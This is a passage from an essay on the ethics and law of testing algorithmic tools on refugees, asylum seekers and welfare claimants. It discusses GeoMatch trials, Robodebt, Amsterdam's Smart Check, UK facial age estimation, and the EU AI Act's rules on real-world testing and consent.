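If the backtests had already shown that GeoMatch worked, placing a thousand households at random would have been wrong. The people in charge had high hopes. The Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, said publicly that ETH Zurich predicted a significant rise in employment and a fall in welfare costs, according to AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), an entry in a register of public algorithms updated in 2024. It is also hard to find an expert who thought in 2020 that a lottery would do better than GeoMatch.

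But MacKay's rule requires only reasonable doubt about whether GeoMatch was better than the lottery, and there were good grounds for doubt. Nobody had tried the method on new arrivals and measured the result. Placement officers might have ignored it, and the SEM's version had less data and tighter quotas than the backtested version. GeoMatch's developers had written in 2018 that the algorithm should ideally go through a randomised trial. The results for 2020 and 2021 justified this caution.

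Experts could also have doubted whether a canton with better job prospects is a better place to live, but this adds little to the case for equipoise. A refugee may care more about living near a good clinic, or near a cousin, whom the rules do not count as close family. MacKay holds that one policy is superior to another if experts can reasonably expect it to achieve a more valuable set of outcomes overall, so a gain in employment is not enough if something more important might get worse. But the usual procedure ignored cousins and clinics too. The case for equipoise therefore rests mainly on doubt about the size and reliability of the job gains, which I think any fair-minded expert would have shared in 2020.

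Scarcity could not have justified the Swiss lottery as it did the Mexican one. Bansak and colleagues put the running cost of GeoMatch at 50 Swiss francs per adult, so the SEM could have afforded it for everyone. Given that low cost, and now that there is direct evidence of a gain, another Swiss trial with a randomly placed control group would be hard to justify. A fair next trial would compare GeoMatch with an improved version.

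### What the control group was owed

The SEM placed the control group the same way it placed refugees outside the trial, in a canton chosen within the quotas without regard to their job prospects. No household was worse off than if the trial had never happened. About 50 control households missed out on having a working adult, but about 100 of the 2,000 households would have if the SEM had placed everyone the old way. Objecting to the trial but not to the old procedure is an example of Meyer's A/B illusion.

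It is less certain that the old procedure was what refugees were owed. Earlier Swiss research, which Bansak and colleagues cite, found that placing people on the side of the French-German language border that matches their own language more than doubles their employment over the first five years. Other research found that people do slightly better in cantons where more of their compatriots live. The best proven attainable policy may therefore have used these findings, and the nationality quotas largely prevented both groups from benefiting. However, few people in the trial would have gained from matching by language, since most were native speakers of languages such as Dari, Turkish and Kurmanji. The SEM also cannot change the quotas by itself, because they are set in an ordinance of the Federal Council, the Swiss government. The trial fits MacKay's exception for agencies that lack the power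 to do better, although the government as a whole might still have been treating refugees unjustly.

Clinical equipoise would also require researchers to stop the trial once the evidence settled the question. The evidence could not have settled it in time here. The first households completed their three years in early 2023, a few months before the last ones entered the trial, and showed no clear gain.

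### Approval, consent and notice

The SEM's board authorised the trial, and the researchers designed it in consultation with the cantons. Stanford's review board approved it before it began. ETH Zurich's ethics commission accepted that approval as sufficient for its own researchers, and a committee at Dartmouth College approved the study too. The Stanford board waived informed consent because the trial was part of routine administrative placement and the analysis used administrative records. Bansak and colleagues mention no consultation with refugees, no notice to the people in the trial and no way to opt out.

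The board's reasons make it plausible that the trial added little risk, but they do not show that asking for consent would have been difficult. If MacKay and Chakrabarti are right about a government's right to rule, the SEM did not need consent to choose a canton by a new method. But the people being placed could not vote, and MacKay later held that an agency should tell the people affected by an experiment about it and hear their concerns.

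The SEM could have told everyone about the trial and still hidden which method had chosen a household's canton, which was all that blinding required. A paragraph in each person's own language would have been enough to explain that the SEM was comparing two ways of choosing a canton and that a computer drew lots between them. It would also have said that one method used the person's age, nationality and family details to predict where they might find work, and that nobody would know which method had been used for them. As in the open test suggested for the Home Office, both groups would have got the same notice.

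An opt-out was also feasible. The SEM could have offered it before the lottery and placed anyone who refused in the usual way. If one household in five had refused, the researchers would have needed about ten more months to reach 2,000, and the findings would have applied only to people willing to take part. Unusually, officials had an acceptable alternative ready for anyone who refused, though refusing would not have let anyone choose where to live.

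The Immigration Policy Lab publicly announced the trial in 2018, saying it would include 2,000 people and place half of them randomly. But an Afghan who arrived in 2021 was unlikely to have read an announcement from a research group. The lab also said that the algorithm "gives each person the best possible match", which is not true of Leyla. A notice to each refugee would have had to say that the software aims for the best total result across everyone it places and may not choose the best canton for that person.

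### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Bansak and colleagues remark that a refugee behind a "veil of ignorance" would have reason to prefer the job prospects under GeoMatch. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know who in it they would be. Bansak and colleagues make the remark in a statistical passage, after showing that the GeoMatch group did as well or better at almost every level of employment, and do not offer it as a reason for not asking refugees for consent. But it could be used to argue that trials of this kind don't need consent where any reasonable person would have agreed.

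This is hypothetical consent, and the Swiss trial is a strong case for it. Someone who knew nothing about their own file could expect the usual placement without the trial, but with it would have an even chance of a placement that was probably better. If jobs were all that mattered, it would be odd to refuse the trial.

Amir and Leyla would both accept GeoMatch behind the veil, because it raises the average chance of work from 20% to 22.5%. But real people know who they are, and Leyla would do better with the coin. Bansak and colleagues note that their results compare the two groups as a whole and cannot show which individuals gained or lost. The veil argument also covers only job prospects, and a refugee might reasonably accept a worse chance of work to live near a friend.

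The larger weakness of this argument is that people who would have agreed to the trial still did not agree to it, and they had no chance to give a reason for refusing that nobody else had thought of. Hypothetical consent is most useful when people cannot be asked, as with an unconscious patient, but the SEM could have asked the people in this trial. The argument does show that the trial was reasonable to offer, which is a good reason to run it but does not justify hiding it from them.

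### GeoMatch in the Netherlands

COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, began a GeoMatch project in 2021 and is testing the tool on people who have received permission to stay. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues obtained 35 internal documents with the help of journalists, and they describe the placement process in *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (2026). A COA employee first interviews the refugee. GeoMatch then suggests three of the country's 35 labour market regions, and the employee may add up to three more. A separate official chooses from the list, with no direct input from the refugee.

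COA's project plan presents GeoMatch as a way to make placement more objective and to help refugees find work and become independent. It aims to raise employment in the first year by four percentage points, an improvement of a third. The agency's website says that the software finds patterns people cannot, while respecting each municipality's quota. It also tells refugees that a computer system uses their data to estimate their chances of work in different regions. Beyond this short statement, Alajak and colleagues found no procedure for explaining GeoMatch to refugees and no mention of a right to opt out.

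They also object that the tool maximises the total, so it may give up one person's best region for someone else's benefit, and that it counts a household as a success if anyone in it works during the first year, even for a day. In the models' predictions, age, country of origin, language, sex and marital status generally count for more than work experience, which the researchers see as a risk of discrimination. They criticise the fact that staff cannot see which factors led to a suggestion. COA and the developers withheld these because they agreed that focusing on individual predictions would give an "incomplete picture". Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that COA plans a large rollout anyway, and that the researchers want such experiments on vulnerable groups to stop at least until the systems are transparent and open to audit.

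The criticisms of the employment measure and of the lack of notice seem right. A day's work is a poor target when the Swiss gains were clearest for lasting jobs. The evidence of discrimination is weaker. Alajak and colleagues worked from documents and did not test what the tool recommends, and a chart of which variables matter most does not show who gets worse placements. They also find it significant that "male" ranks high in the charts while "female" is missing, but a yes-or-no variable for being male records women as well.

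The developers estimated that GeoMatch would save €5.3 million a year, or €4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues, who found these figures, read them as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the business case. The figures also mean that COA could drop those predictors and keep about 85% of the expected savings, so it has little excuse for using them.

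The Swiss result does not settle the Dutch dispute, because the two countries started from different procedures. GeoMatch had to beat a lottery in Switzerland, but in the Netherlands it has to improve on the judgement of employees who, since 2016, have interviewed refugees and weighed their work prospects, relatives and medical needs. It may well do so, but the Swiss trial cannot show this because nobody in it met the refugees. The Transfer Project's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* similarly notes that when a policy has worked only in a small trial, researchers may struggle to tell whether equipoise still holds as it is scaled up.

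A fair Dutch trial is thus still possible. COA could draw lots to decide which cases get GeoMatch's three suggestions, and let employees make their own recommendations in the rest. It could measure lasting employment for each adult, ask refugees a year later whether they are content with where they live, and report the results separately for women and for each large nationality. Employees already interview every refugee, so they could explain the trial and ask for consent during that interview.

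## Who carries the risk and who gets the benefit

Both groups in the Swiss trial were assigned to cantons under the same quotas, so neither had much reason to complain that the other was treated better. They could still have asked why Switzerland ran the trial on refugees, and the answer is that it lets nearly everyone else choose where to live. In other cases it is less clear why the operator chose the people it tests on, or who will benefit from what it learns.

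Research ethics requires fair subject selection, a rule the Belmont Report drew from its principle of justice. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady made it one of seven requirements in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000). Researchers should choose subjects according to the aims of the study, not because those people are vulnerable or easy to recruit. A company that wants to improve its speech recognition therefore has no good reason to use prisoners, even if a prison holds the largest archive of recordings.

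MacKay and Saylor argued in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection* (2020) that choosing research subjects fairly involves four demands. Researchers should include groups that need the knowledge, avoid loading the risks onto one group, give individuals a fair chance to join studies that may benefit them, and fairly distribute any risks to outsiders, such as the relatives on a monitored prison call. These demands can conflict. Testing an asylum tool on asylum seekers includes them in the research, but it also adds a risk to people who already carry many.

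### Moving tests to where protection is weaker

"Ethics dumping", a term the European Commission took up in the 2010s, means taking research that would not be allowed at home to another country, usually a poorer one. One much-debated example is a set of American-funded trials of cervical cancer screening in India, in which the comparison groups got no screening. Defenders said that most Indian women were not screened anyway. Critics replied that the United States would not have accepted such a comparison group. The *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings* (2018) mostly supports the critics' view. Under the code, a practice that a rich country bans or severely restricts should not ordinarily go ahead in a poor one, though there are exceptions for local conditions.

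Mohamed, Png and Isaac applied the idea to software in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections while building a business in Britain and the United States, where data protection was stronger.

An operator can do much the same without leaving the country, by choosing to test on people who have no lawyers. This is hard to prove because the choice may have an ordinary explanation. A border agency, for example, may test a border tool at the border because it will be used there. We can ask whether the operator would run the same test, with the same safeguards, on people who could refuse or sue. If it would not, it is relying on its subjects' weakness, even if it also has other reasons.

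### Why a small risk can still be unfair

Even if the expected harm to each person is slight, it may be wrong to run a test on people who can't object, partly because small risks add up when they keep falling on the same people. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists Home Office systems that estimate age, summarise interviews, prioritise cases and search the phones of people who entered irregularly. If a claimant goes through five systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. An ethics committee that reviewed each system separately might approve all five without considering the combined risk.

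Estimates of harm are also less reliable when the subjects have little power. A bank soon hears from customers it has annoyed, but asylum seekers can't complain about AI summaries they don't know exist, so the risk will look small. An operator that bears none of the harm from its mistakes also has less reason to look for them.

Even with an accurate estimate, the reason for choosing these people would matter. If an agency tests on refugees because they won't make trouble, it is taking advantage of their dependence. They can reasonably resent this even if nothing goes wrong.

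The objection is that excluding powerless people from tests can hurt them more than including them, as it hurt the prisoners who could not get HIV drugs. Software that nobody has tested on refugees will still reach them eventually, and they would then bear its risks without anyone measuring those risks. As with prisoners, the objection's strength depends on how much reason people have to want what the test might deliver, and this differs greatly across the next three cases.

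### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It used a simple calculation and no machine learning. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held yearly totals. The software divided the year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

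Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims a benefit for the other half and correctly reports earning nothing. The software averages this income over the year, to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit. The student was paid the right amount but now has a debt of A$2,600.

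Until Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the person, who had to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. If the person didn't reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the average stood.

The department's trials mainly tested whether the process ran. Staff applied averages by hand in a preliminary phase from 2015, and the department released the online version to a limited group in July 2016, about two months before the general rollout. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, and it had not. Staff could have done this without testing the system on claimants, by taking old cases for which they already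 had payslips and comparing the true debt with the averaged one.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals began to reject averaged debts. The department dealt with those cases individually and kept sending letters, but did not appeal to the level where rulings were published.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. Its head, the retired judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry found that the proposal put to Cabinet was misleading about the need to change the law, and heard from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

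The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million in compensation, on top of about A$750 million in refunds. The government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion in all from some 433,000 people, and it dropped the debts it had not yet collected. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

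The exclusion argument does not apply to Robodebt, because no claimant wanted what it delivered and they would have lost nothing by being left out. The savings went to the budget, while claimants had to check the debts themselves, often without the documents or the money for advice. If the tax office had sent company directors bills based on guesses and told them to find five-year-old payslips, their accountants would presumably have got the scheme stopped within weeks.

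### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Smart Check, a model the city built to select welfare applications for closer checks for error or fraud. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many with migrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud.

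The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to an applicant's score, and trained it on past investigations. Smart Check used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications. The designers left out nationality, sex and age, and also postcodes, which could have stood in for ethnicity. They consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it.

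The first version was biased anyway, wrongly flagging applicants with a migrant background much more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose caseworkers had marked 60 of 100 migrant files as worth investigating, but only 40 of 100 Dutch files. If each marked migrant file counts as 0.83 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.25, the migrant group comes to about 50 marked and 50 unmarked cases. The opposite weights do the same for the Dutch group. A model trained on the adjusted data no longer learns that migrants are more suspect. In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting brought the two groups' rates of wrongful flags close together.

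The city then tried the model on live applications for about three months in 2023, aiming to investigate fewer people and choose them better. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigating. The city had corrected the model's bias in the laboratory, but with real applicants the bias came back in another form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

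The Participation Council, which advises the city and includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project before the pilot. Its members objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects and, after the childcare scandal, did not trust assurances about fairness. City officials saw the model as a way to spare honest applicants an intrusive check. The city dropped the project in November 2023 after spending roughly half a million euros.

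The pilot does fairly well on subject selection. The city could answer its question only with welfare applications, it could have used the answer for the same people, and officials stopped the pilot when the results were bad. Claimants stood to gain if the model worked, because wrongful investigations fall on them. But the city decided what counted as a gain. The council would have preferred fewer investigations of any kind, and a test of which applicants to investigate could not show whether the council was right.

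If the city had accepted the council's refusal, it would have saved money and spared some applicants a needless investigation. But other cities could still have believed that reweighting solves the problem. Much of the pilot's benefit therefore went to people outside Amsterdam, while the burden fell on the applicants who faced extra questions in 2023.

### Age estimation for young asylum seekers

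The British government plans to estimate young asylum seekers' ages from photographs of their faces. The technology comes from shops and websites, which use it to keep children away from alcohol and pornography. Services that must be sure their customers are over 18 commonly turn away anyone who looks under 25, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. An adult the software wrongly stops can show a driving licence. At the border, the mistake that matters most is taking a child for an adult. Officials need an estimate there because the asylum seekers have no document to show.

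When officers doubt that someone is a child, they make an initial decision on arrival. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) explains that they may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest they are "significantly over 18". Anyone else goes to a local authority for further assessment. Jha's *Classified Before Heard* (2026) points out that officers make this decision before a social worker is involved and usually before a lawyer is, and that the person can challenge it only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, a child mistaken for an adult may have to share a bedroom with strangers and may face detention and removal. The opposite mistake can harm children by placing an adult in their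 home or school.

Officers already misjudge many children as adults. According to the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026), officers judged 1,885 people to be adults at their first assessment in the second half of 2025. By April 2026, social workers or others had found 326 of them to be children, and 377 were still waiting for a new decision. The error rate was at least 17%, and would be 37% if everyone waiting turned out to be a child. Some of the 936 who had no second assessment may also be children. Dorling's *First-ever Home Office data reveals hundreds of child refugees wrongly treated* reports that at least 755 children were wrongly judged to be adults in 2025, based on local authority figures that the Helen Bamber Foundation collected.

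These children have the most to gain from a better method. The government also reasonably says, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament, that software is quicker and cheaper than the bone X-rays and MRI scans it considered before. Software is also less intrusive. So the exclusion argument applies here, provided the software does better than the officers or helps them do better.

#### What the tests found

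An internal Home Office report from April 2025, which Lighthouse Reports obtained after the department refused to release it, compared seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. The best supplier's algorithm estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. The average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was twice that for other groups. For girls from the region it was 4.6 years, which could lead to a 14-year-old being classed as an adult. People from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group to have their ages assessed in 2025.

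It is unclear whether that supplier was Cognitec, the German company whose algorithm the government has since bought, so Lighthouse Reports also analysed Cognitec's results in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On webcam photographs taken by border officers, the algorithm judged more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over. On better photographs from immigration offices, it did so for more than a third. Across all the photographs, it judged more than half of West African 16-year-olds to be adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds.

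Operators can reduce these errors by raising the threshold, so that the software must estimate someone's age as well above 18 before they count as an adult. With a threshold of 24, far fewer children are misjudged as adults, but Lighthouse Reports found that a West African 16-year-old was then more than ten times as likely to be misjudged as an Eastern European one. A higher threshold may still be better for both groups. For example, if errors fell from 50 to 10 in every hundred West African children and from 25 to one in every hundred Eastern European children, the ratio would rise from two to ten, but 40 fewer West African children in every hundred would be misjudged.

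#### The government's reply

The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the tool is an additional source of information that "does not replace or overrule human judgement", and that officials will treat uncertain cases as children. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the tests independently. In a July 2026 parliamentary answer, the Home Office (2026) called the results promising and said differences between groups had been a crucial part of the testing. It had not yet decided how officers would see the estimates or how much weight they should give them. Cognitec said its bias was low compared with other algorithms of similar accuracy. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups are both falling in newer algorithms.

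The promise about uncertain cases offers limited reassurance, because officers already work under that rule and still misjudged at least 326 children in six months. The rule helps only when officers feel uncertain, and an estimate of "22" may remove their doubt. The department's own guide says the tool will give staff greater confidence.

#### From an error rate to a number of children

Since officers make the decision, an error rate of two-thirds does not mean that two-thirds of the children will end up in adult housing. How many do depends on how officers react to the estimate. An example with round numbers shows what matters. Assume that:

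- officers doubt the ages of 3,000 children a year, close to what the official figures suggest
- without software they wrongly treat one in five, or 600, as adults
- every child is 16, because NIST's report cards cover only ages 16 and 25
- when officers would have said "child" and the software says "adult", they switch to "adult" one time in ten
- when officers would have said "adult" and the software says "child", they switch to "child" half the time, because the rules favour the child
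- the software's mistakes are unrelated to the officers'.

| | Estimated to be 18 or over | Newly treated as adults | Spared by the software | Total treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | – | 600 |
| Border photographs (two-thirds misjudged) | 2,000 | 160 | 100 | 660 |
| Office photographs (one-third misjudged) | 1,000 | 80 | 200 | 480 |

The software puts 60 more children a year in the adult system when photographs are poor, and keeps 120 out when they are good. If officers followed an "adult" estimate one time in four instead of one in ten, the total with border photographs would be 900. These figures assume that officers and the software make mistakes independently. The software would probably spare fewer children than this suggests, because a face aged by months of hunger and sun is likely to mislead both.

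Under the same assumptions, officers alone would misjudge 200 of every 1,000 children from each region. If the software puts half of the West Africans and a quarter of the Eastern Europeans at 18 or over, the number misjudged would fall to 190 for West Africans and 145 for Eastern Europeans. Eastern Europeans would get most of the improvement, but Europeans made up less than 2% of the people assessed in 2025.

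#### Testing on the people it is meant for

So far, the Home Office has tested the tool on stored photographs, which is the right place to start because no child's treatment depends on the result. But most of the 2.5 million images came from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people had photographs taken at first encounter, when officers would use the tool. Those photographs were so much worse that the tests could not show whether poor lighting or the strain of the journey had made the estimates less accurate.

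Sixty-three organisations wrote to the minister in June 2026, in an open letter published as Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026). They argued that the software could work only if its makers had trained it on asylum-seeking children, whose consent nobody could lawfully have obtained. The government later replied that the core model had not been trained on Home Office operational data. This partly answers the worry about consent, but if the letter is right about the training the software needs, it gives more reason to doubt its accuracy.

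A harder problem is that testers need to know a person's real age to measure the error, and the software will be used on children whose age nobody can establish. A later assessment by social workers is better than an officer's glance, but it is still an estimate. The department could get closer by asking young refugees who have since obtained birth certificates or passports, and whose cases are settled, whether it may use the photographs taken when they arrived. They could refuse without penalty. There might be only a few hundred of them, but they would resemble the people the software will be used on.

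Outsiders can't yet judge how far the department has gone in this direction. When the organisations wrote, it had not published its test results or its equality and privacy impact assessments. Foxglove, which co-wrote the letter, was still asking for the impact assessments in October through its campaign *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026). The government disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before it announced the plan, and two former members told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had consulted them. But according to Parallel Parliament, a minister promised in October 2025 that people who undergo age estimation in live cases will receive full information.

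Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* calls on the government to scrap the plan, and warns that advisory tools tend to become decisive ones. A narrower use would avoid much of the danger. Officers would first record their own decision without seeing an estimate. If they decided "adult" but the software estimated an age below a generous threshold, the case would have to go to a local authority. Officers would ignore estimates above the threshold. With the table's error rates and a threshold of 18, this would spare 200 children a year from being wrongly treated as adults, even with border photographs, because officers could no longer overrule a "child" estimate. It would not cause any other children to be wrongly treated as adults. A higher threshold would spare more. Some adults would also get through to children's services, and social workers would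 have more cases to assess, so the government would have to fund the extra assessments and house doubtful cases apart from younger children. The rule would do little to catch adults posing as children, but the burden of the software's mistakes would fall on the state that chose to use it.

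## What the law requires of tests in real conditions

Britain has no statute on testing AI systems in live use, so only general law on matters such as data protection and equality limits how the Home Office tries out its age estimation software. The European Union regulates such tests through its AI Act, a 2024 law whose main provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. People in a test must usually give free consent. But the rules cover only tests, so an authority that puts its system straight into use may not need consent.

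### Which tests the Act covers

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system goes on the market or into service. The same paragraph excludes testing in real-world conditions from this exemption, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A university cannot rely on this if it tests a commercial chatbot on patients, because the chatbot was not built for research. Calling a product a "beta" does not exempt it either, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), because even free supply or in-house use can count as putting a system into service.

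Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A trial that follows the rules does not count as putting the system into service. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system, can therefore test it on real people before it meets every requirement for a finished product.

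The main rules, in Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including law enforcement, border control, examining asylum claims and deciding on public benefits. The list does not clearly cover a tool like GeoMatch, which recommends where refugees should live after their claims succeed.

### Plan, approval and time limit

Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to first write a plan covering the test's aims, method, location, population and duration. The provider sends it to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products meet legal requirements. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Article 60 does not itself require an ethics review, but any review required by other laws still applies. The full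 conditions are on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page.

Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard whatever the system recommends. A deportation is harder to reverse than a wrong fraud flag, which officials can easily delete from a file.

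A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why, without new approval. This limit prevents pilots from continuing as Building Blocks did in Jordan, but it also restricts what a test can show. The Swiss placement trial took 42 months to enrol 2,000 households. In 12 months it would have enrolled about 570, and the margin of error on its main result would have grown from about two percentage points to about four, too wide to distinguish the 2.2-point gain from chance.

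### Consent and vulnerable groups

Article 61 requires the provider to obtain "freely-given informed consent" before the test begins, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. The provider must explain in clear language the test's purpose, its expected duration and any inconvenience. It must also tell people that they can refuse, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment, and can have their personal data deleted. Leaving does not undo what the provider has already done, which may include training a model on the data.

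Article 60 also requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable "due to their age or disability". It does not mention people who are vulnerable because they are detained or depend on the operator for food, income or protection. Legislators considered such vulnerabilities elsewhere in the Act. Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's "specific social or economic situation", and Article 7 requires the Commission to consider imbalances of power when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list.

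One defence of the narrower wording is that the consent rule already protects dependent people, because consent is not freely given by someone who can't refuse. But the rule doesn't protect them when the law waives consent.

### The exception for law enforcement

Article 60 waives consent "in the case of law enforcement" if asking for it would prevent the system from being tested, neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people in it, and the provider deletes their personal data afterwards.

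The second condition is strict. Suppose police test software that picks out suspected pickpockets on station cameras. If officers stop someone because of an alert, the test has harmed that person, even if the alert was right. In practice the police can only run the software without officers acting on its alerts, so the test can't show whether officers would trust it too much.

Article 60's clause on consent mentions only law enforcement, while its provisions on registration also list migration, asylum and border control. The consent wording therefore does not extend to those areas as such. The Act defines law enforcement as work by or for law enforcement authorities to prevent, detect or prosecute crimes, carry out criminal penalties or guard against threats to public security. Deciding whether someone is a refugee does not fit this definition. However, irregular entry is a crime in some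 member states, and a border police force there could argue that its screening tool detects offences.

Prisons carry out criminal penalties, so they probably fall within the exception. If so, a European prison could test a call-monitoring model like the one from Securus without inmates' consent, but it could not act on any flags the model raised against them.

Outsiders will seldom learn of these tests. The provider must enter each one in an EU database, but under Article 71 only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can see the entry, unless the provider agrees to publish it. Tests in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate secure section with shorter entries. These leave out the summary of the test plan, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists among the contents of an ordinary entry. If the police have also waived consent, the people in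 the test may never find out about it, and once the provider has deleted their data, they would struggle to prove that the test harmed them.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Article 57 provides another route, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. Participation is voluntary and open to any innovative system, whether or not it is high-risk. Companies that keep to the plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act but remain liable for damage.

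The Act is less clear about consent when tests on real people take place inside a sandbox. Article 61 requires consent for tests under Article 60, which covers tests outside sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, the regulator and the participating companies agree on the safeguards. The sandbox plan must now include the real-world testing plan from Article 60, but that article makes consent a separate condition, not part of the testing plan. A careful regulator would still require consent.

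The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that providers might choose the countries with the least strict sandboxes. The Commission can reduce that risk by setting common rules. It published draft rules and took comments until 13 January 2026, but in April the research service reported that the Commission had not yet adopted any.

The Brussels Times reports that on 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes for new products of all kinds, which allows temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). According to Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), the proposal behind it was not binding.

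### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 to allow more real-world testing. Providers may now also use Article 60 to test AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Under a new Article 60a, member states may allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. Their rules must require consent but need not require that outputs be reversible. The Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, so it is unclear whether a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car would have to consent.

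The Omnibus also moved several deadlines:

- Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned.
- The requirements for high-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as benefits and asylum, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.
- The requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay occurred because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service keeps up to date. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

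The Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, but not the testing rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the extended version of those rules to 2 August 2026. The better reading is that Article 60 can apply before Article 6 does, because it refers directly to the existing list in Annex III. A provider could argue, however, that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, which would leave Article 60 with nothing to cover.

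An authority that wants to test a benefits or asylum tool under Article 60 now needs an approved plan and everyone's consent. But because of the delay, the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 if it puts the same tool into service for everybody. A public authority that puts the tool into service before then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly in the meantime.

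| | Test under Article 60 | Law enforcement test without consent | Test in a sandbox | Rollout before December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Yes, or 30 days' silence | Yes, or 30 days' silence | Plan agreed with the regulator | None |
| Consent | Required | Waived | Not expressly required | Not required |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six | Set in the plan | None |
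| Effect on a person's case | Allowed if reversible | No negative effect allowed | Depends on agreed safeguards | Limited only by the banned practices |

The table covers only the AI Act, and an operator must comply with other laws in every column. Even so, the Act writes the A/B illusion into law by imposing the heaviest duties on the operator that tries to find out whether its system works. The gap will narrow from December 2027, when public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They will also have to tell people that it is used to help decide their case, but they still won't need consent.

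### Data protection law

An operator also needs a legal ground for using personal data, separate from any consent to take part in the test. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one possible ground, but it must be freely given. According to Recital 43, in the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly where a public authority is asking for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross reached the same view about biometrics and people who need aid. Public bodies therefore usually rely on a task the law gives them, such as paying benefits.

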